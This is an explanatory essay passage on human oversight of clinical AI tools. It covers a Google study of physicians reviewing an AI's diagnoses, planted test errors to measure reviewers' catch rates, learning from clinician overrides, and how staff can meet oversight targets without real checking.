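Google researchers tested a design that makes review a separate job. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) describes an AI system that interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. A second AI agent screens each message for such advice. The system then drafts a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads the case, edits it if necessary, and either approves the message or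 asks for a follow-up consultation.

The team designed the review screen after interviewing ten outpatient physicians. It shows the full transcript beside the AI's note, so the reviewer can check the note against the transcript instead of relying on memory, as doctors with AI scribes often do.

The trial used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians did not know whether a person or the AI had done the interview. They approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases. Each review took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study.

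Independent physicians preferred the AI's diagnoses and notes to those of both human groups, but the review added little. The reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in only about 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of cases by an automated rating, so there was room for improvement. The independent physicians rated the reviewers' final decisions favourably in only half of the AI's cases.

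These reviewers had a purpose-built screen, no patient waiting, and instructions to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. A separate stage can ensure that somebody opens the output and has time to examine it, but these results suggest it does much less to help them recognise errors. Some edits may have been useful in other ways, such as by adding advice on when to seek urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not replicate existing practice and probably underestimates clinicians.

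A hospital or regulator could also loosen review over time. Suppose an AI prescribes for a mild skin complaint and can choose only from a short list of low-risk drugs. A physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions for the next 400 after the fact, and then check a weekly sample.

Starting with strict review and low-risk drugs is sensible, but how much the first 100 patients reveal about the AI's error rate depends on how well the physician checks. If she found no errors and would have recognised any that occurred, the true rate would probably be below 3%. If she would have recognised only half of them, it could be nearly 6%. A physician who approved every prescription unread would also report no errors. Because the stages in this example depend only on the number of patients, review would become lighter whether the clean record came from a good AI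 or a careless check. Planting a few wrong prescriptions among the first 100, and blocking them before they reached a pharmacy, would help tell the two apart.

The weekly sample is a much weaker check on individual decisions. If the physician reviewed 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions were faulty, her sample would contain a faulty one in about 18% of weeks. She might notice a sudden rise in errors, but most patients who received a faulty prescription would have to discover it themselves.

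### Seven measures and their evidence

*Designing with frontline staff.* Clinicians can identify obstacles that developers miss. Penda's team redesigned its warnings after watching clinicians use them, and Google's ten physicians asked to see the transcript. Involving staff probably makes them more willing to use a tool, and it makes checking easier, but none of these studies compared error detection with and without it. Staff may also ask for features that make a tool faster to use and its output easier to approve without reading.

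Issuing fewer and better warnings has a clear rationale, but the evidence that it restores attention is disappointing. When one provider switched off its intermediate interaction alerts, acceptance barely rose. Removing useless alerts is still worthwhile because it saves time. Making an alert almost impossible to dismiss changed prescribing much more, but it delayed treatment for four patients.

*Protected review time.* Dutch nurses were much more likely to use workarounds when they had more patients, and emergency doctors opened SHAKED less with each hour of a shift. These findings suggest that time and tiredness matter, but no study described here randomly assigned clinicians protected review time and counted the errors they caught. Google's trial suggests that if a full consultation takes ten minutes, a proper review takes about six, so a physician with 30 cases would need three hours.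 A hospital that allows only 30 seconds per case should expect clinicians to accept AI output without examining it.

*Monitoring of use and overrides.* Feedback has the best evidence of changing what staff do. Penda's coaching roughly halved the share of visits left in red, although the software also improved during those weeks. In London, feedback increased barcode scanning. Both programmes measured whether staff responded to the system, but someone has to read a sample of cases to find out whether they responded correctly.

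*Planted test errors.* Airports test their screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A hospital could similarly plant errors in AI-drafted letters, provided the software holds back any of these letters that a doctor approves. About 90 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate to within ten percentage points. If each of 20 doctors received one a week, their department would have its estimate in under five weeks, but an estimate for one doctor would take nearly two years. The method therefore suits judging an oversight arrangement rather than ranking staff. Planted errors may also keep doctors alert by making errors less rare. The experiments show that researchers can measure catch rates this way, but not that permanent testing makes patients safer.

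*Easy reporting of disagreement.* The easiest report to make is often a false one, such as "barcode unreadable", the first option on the London menu. The newborn system in Kenya is better designed because it logs a response to every recommendation. Adding an optional free-text reason would take little effort. Staff also need assurance that managers won't punish them for disagreeing, which American nurses have had to demand through their union. Nobody has yet shown how much honest reporting a better form produces.

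*Stopping a tool when review lapses.* Hospitals have withdrawn systems before, and the university hospital that suspended its pharmacy module ended up with a safer one. Article 26 requires a hospital to suspend a risky system but does not mention lapsed review as a reason. A hospital could set its own rule in advance, such as switching off AI-drafted letters if doctors catch fewer than half of the planted errors for two months. But switching off a warning system also removes its correct warnings, and staff who depend on drafts may be slow without them. A stopping rule therefore needs a fallback that staff have practised.

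### Overrides as training data

Hospitals that record overrides could also use them to improve the AI. In April 2026, Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude proposed that an AI should learn from overrides as chatbots learn from people's choices between two answers. When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the system would treat this as an expert's preference for the clinician's choice. They divide overrides into five types because different reasons for overriding call for different changes.

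| Why the clinician overrode the AI | What should change |
|---|---|
| She knew something about the patient that was not in the record | The information the AI receives |
| She had the same information and disagreed | The AI's recommendations |
| She lacked time, staff or tools | Nothing in the AI, which should ignore this override |
| A local protocol took priority | The AI's knowledge of local rules |
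| She lacked the skill or confidence to follow the advice | The support she gets |

Confusing these types can make the AI worse. Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 primary care doctors override a correct recommendation for a heart-failure drug because they are unsure how to start it. An AI that treated the overrides as evidence that the drug was a bad choice would stop recommending it, which the researchers call suppression bias.

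They propose giving more weight to skilled clinicians. In simplified form,

P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is how much better the clinician's action is than the AI's recommendation, and β is larger for a more skilled clinician. Suppose the AI's recommendation is better by one unit, so d = −1. A skilled clinician with β = 3 would override it about 5% of the time, and a less skilled one with β = 0.5 about 38% of the time. The system therefore learns less from an override by the second clinician.

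This weighting can't solve the example of the 50 doctors by itself. As long as β is positive, the formula never gives even the least skilled clinician more than a 50% chance of overriding a better recommendation. Because 35 of the 50 doctors (70%) overrode it, the system would still infer that they were right, unless it first identified the overrides caused by a lack of confidence and excluded them. Singh and colleagues plan a second model of clinicians' capabilities for this purpose, but clinicians do not label their overrides, so the system has to infer the reasons from patterns in their behaviour.

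The proposal works only if the overrides used to train the software reflect sound judgement, and their quality varies widely. Reviewers judged 82% of interaction-alert overrides appropriate in the Boston intensive care units, but only 12% in the outpatient clinics. Training on the intensive care overrides might remove useless warnings, but training on the outpatient ones would mostly lead the software to drop good warnings. Money can also distort overrides. Singh and colleagues point out that a doctor paid for each service may gain from referring a patient instead of starting the drug.

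Acceptances pose the opposite risk. If clinicians approve wrong advice without reading it, the AI learns from their approval and becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. Singh and colleagues hope to correct such errors with patients' outcomes, such as blood pressure after 30 days or hospital admission within 90. That is more feasible for chronic diseases, where the same clinicians see the same patients repeatedly, but outcomes also depend on many things besides the decision. The team had not published a validation when it proposed this. Until someone validates the method, a hospital should have experts review a sample of overrides and acceptances before using any of them to update the AI.

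### How people can meet a target without checking

A manager can't observe a clinician's attention, so she measures something that attention normally produces, such as a scan, an edit or time spent on the page. Once staff have a target for that measure, they can reach it without paying attention. Nurses produced perfect scans from copied wristbands, and some physicians in the message experiment edited faulty drafts without correcting the error. This doesn't require dishonesty, because a doctor who is short of time will naturally do the part of the task that her manager counts.

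All seven measures have this weakness in some form.

| Measure | Link it should strengthen | Figure a manager might track | How someone could improve the figure without more checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design with frontline staff | Opening and examination | Staff satisfaction | Consult only enthusiasts |
| Fewer and better warnings | Examination | Override rate | Switch off every alert that staff often override, including the correct ones |
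| Protected review time | Examination | Time spent on each output | Leave the page open while doing something else |
| Monitoring of use and overrides | Opening and examination | Warnings resolved | Write notes that the AI is less likely to flag |
| Planted test errors | Recognition and correction | Planted errors caught | Reject nearly everything, or warn colleagues |
| Easy reporting of disagreement | Correction, and the quality of later outputs | Number of reports | Report trivial disagreements |
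| Stopping a tool when review lapses | All four, if the threat of losing the tool motivates staff | Months above the threshold | Plant easier errors |

Some figures are harder to fake than others. A doctor who rejects every draft catches every planted error, so a hospital should also count how many sound drafts she rejects. Subtracting one share from the other gives a simple score:

score = share of faulty outputs rejected − share of sound outputs rejected

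A doctor who rejects everything, accepts everything or decides at random scores zero. Only someone who distinguishes good outputs from bad can score well. Penda's clinicians rejected 40% of the unsafe red alerts and 22% of the safe ones, for a score of 18 percentage points out of a possible 100.

Staff could still raise this score without reading real outputs more carefully if they learned to recognise the planted errors by their style. Managers who want to keep an AI tool may also be tempted to plant obvious mistakes so that the score stays above the stopping threshold. The person who chooses the errors should therefore have no stake in whether the hospital keeps the tool.
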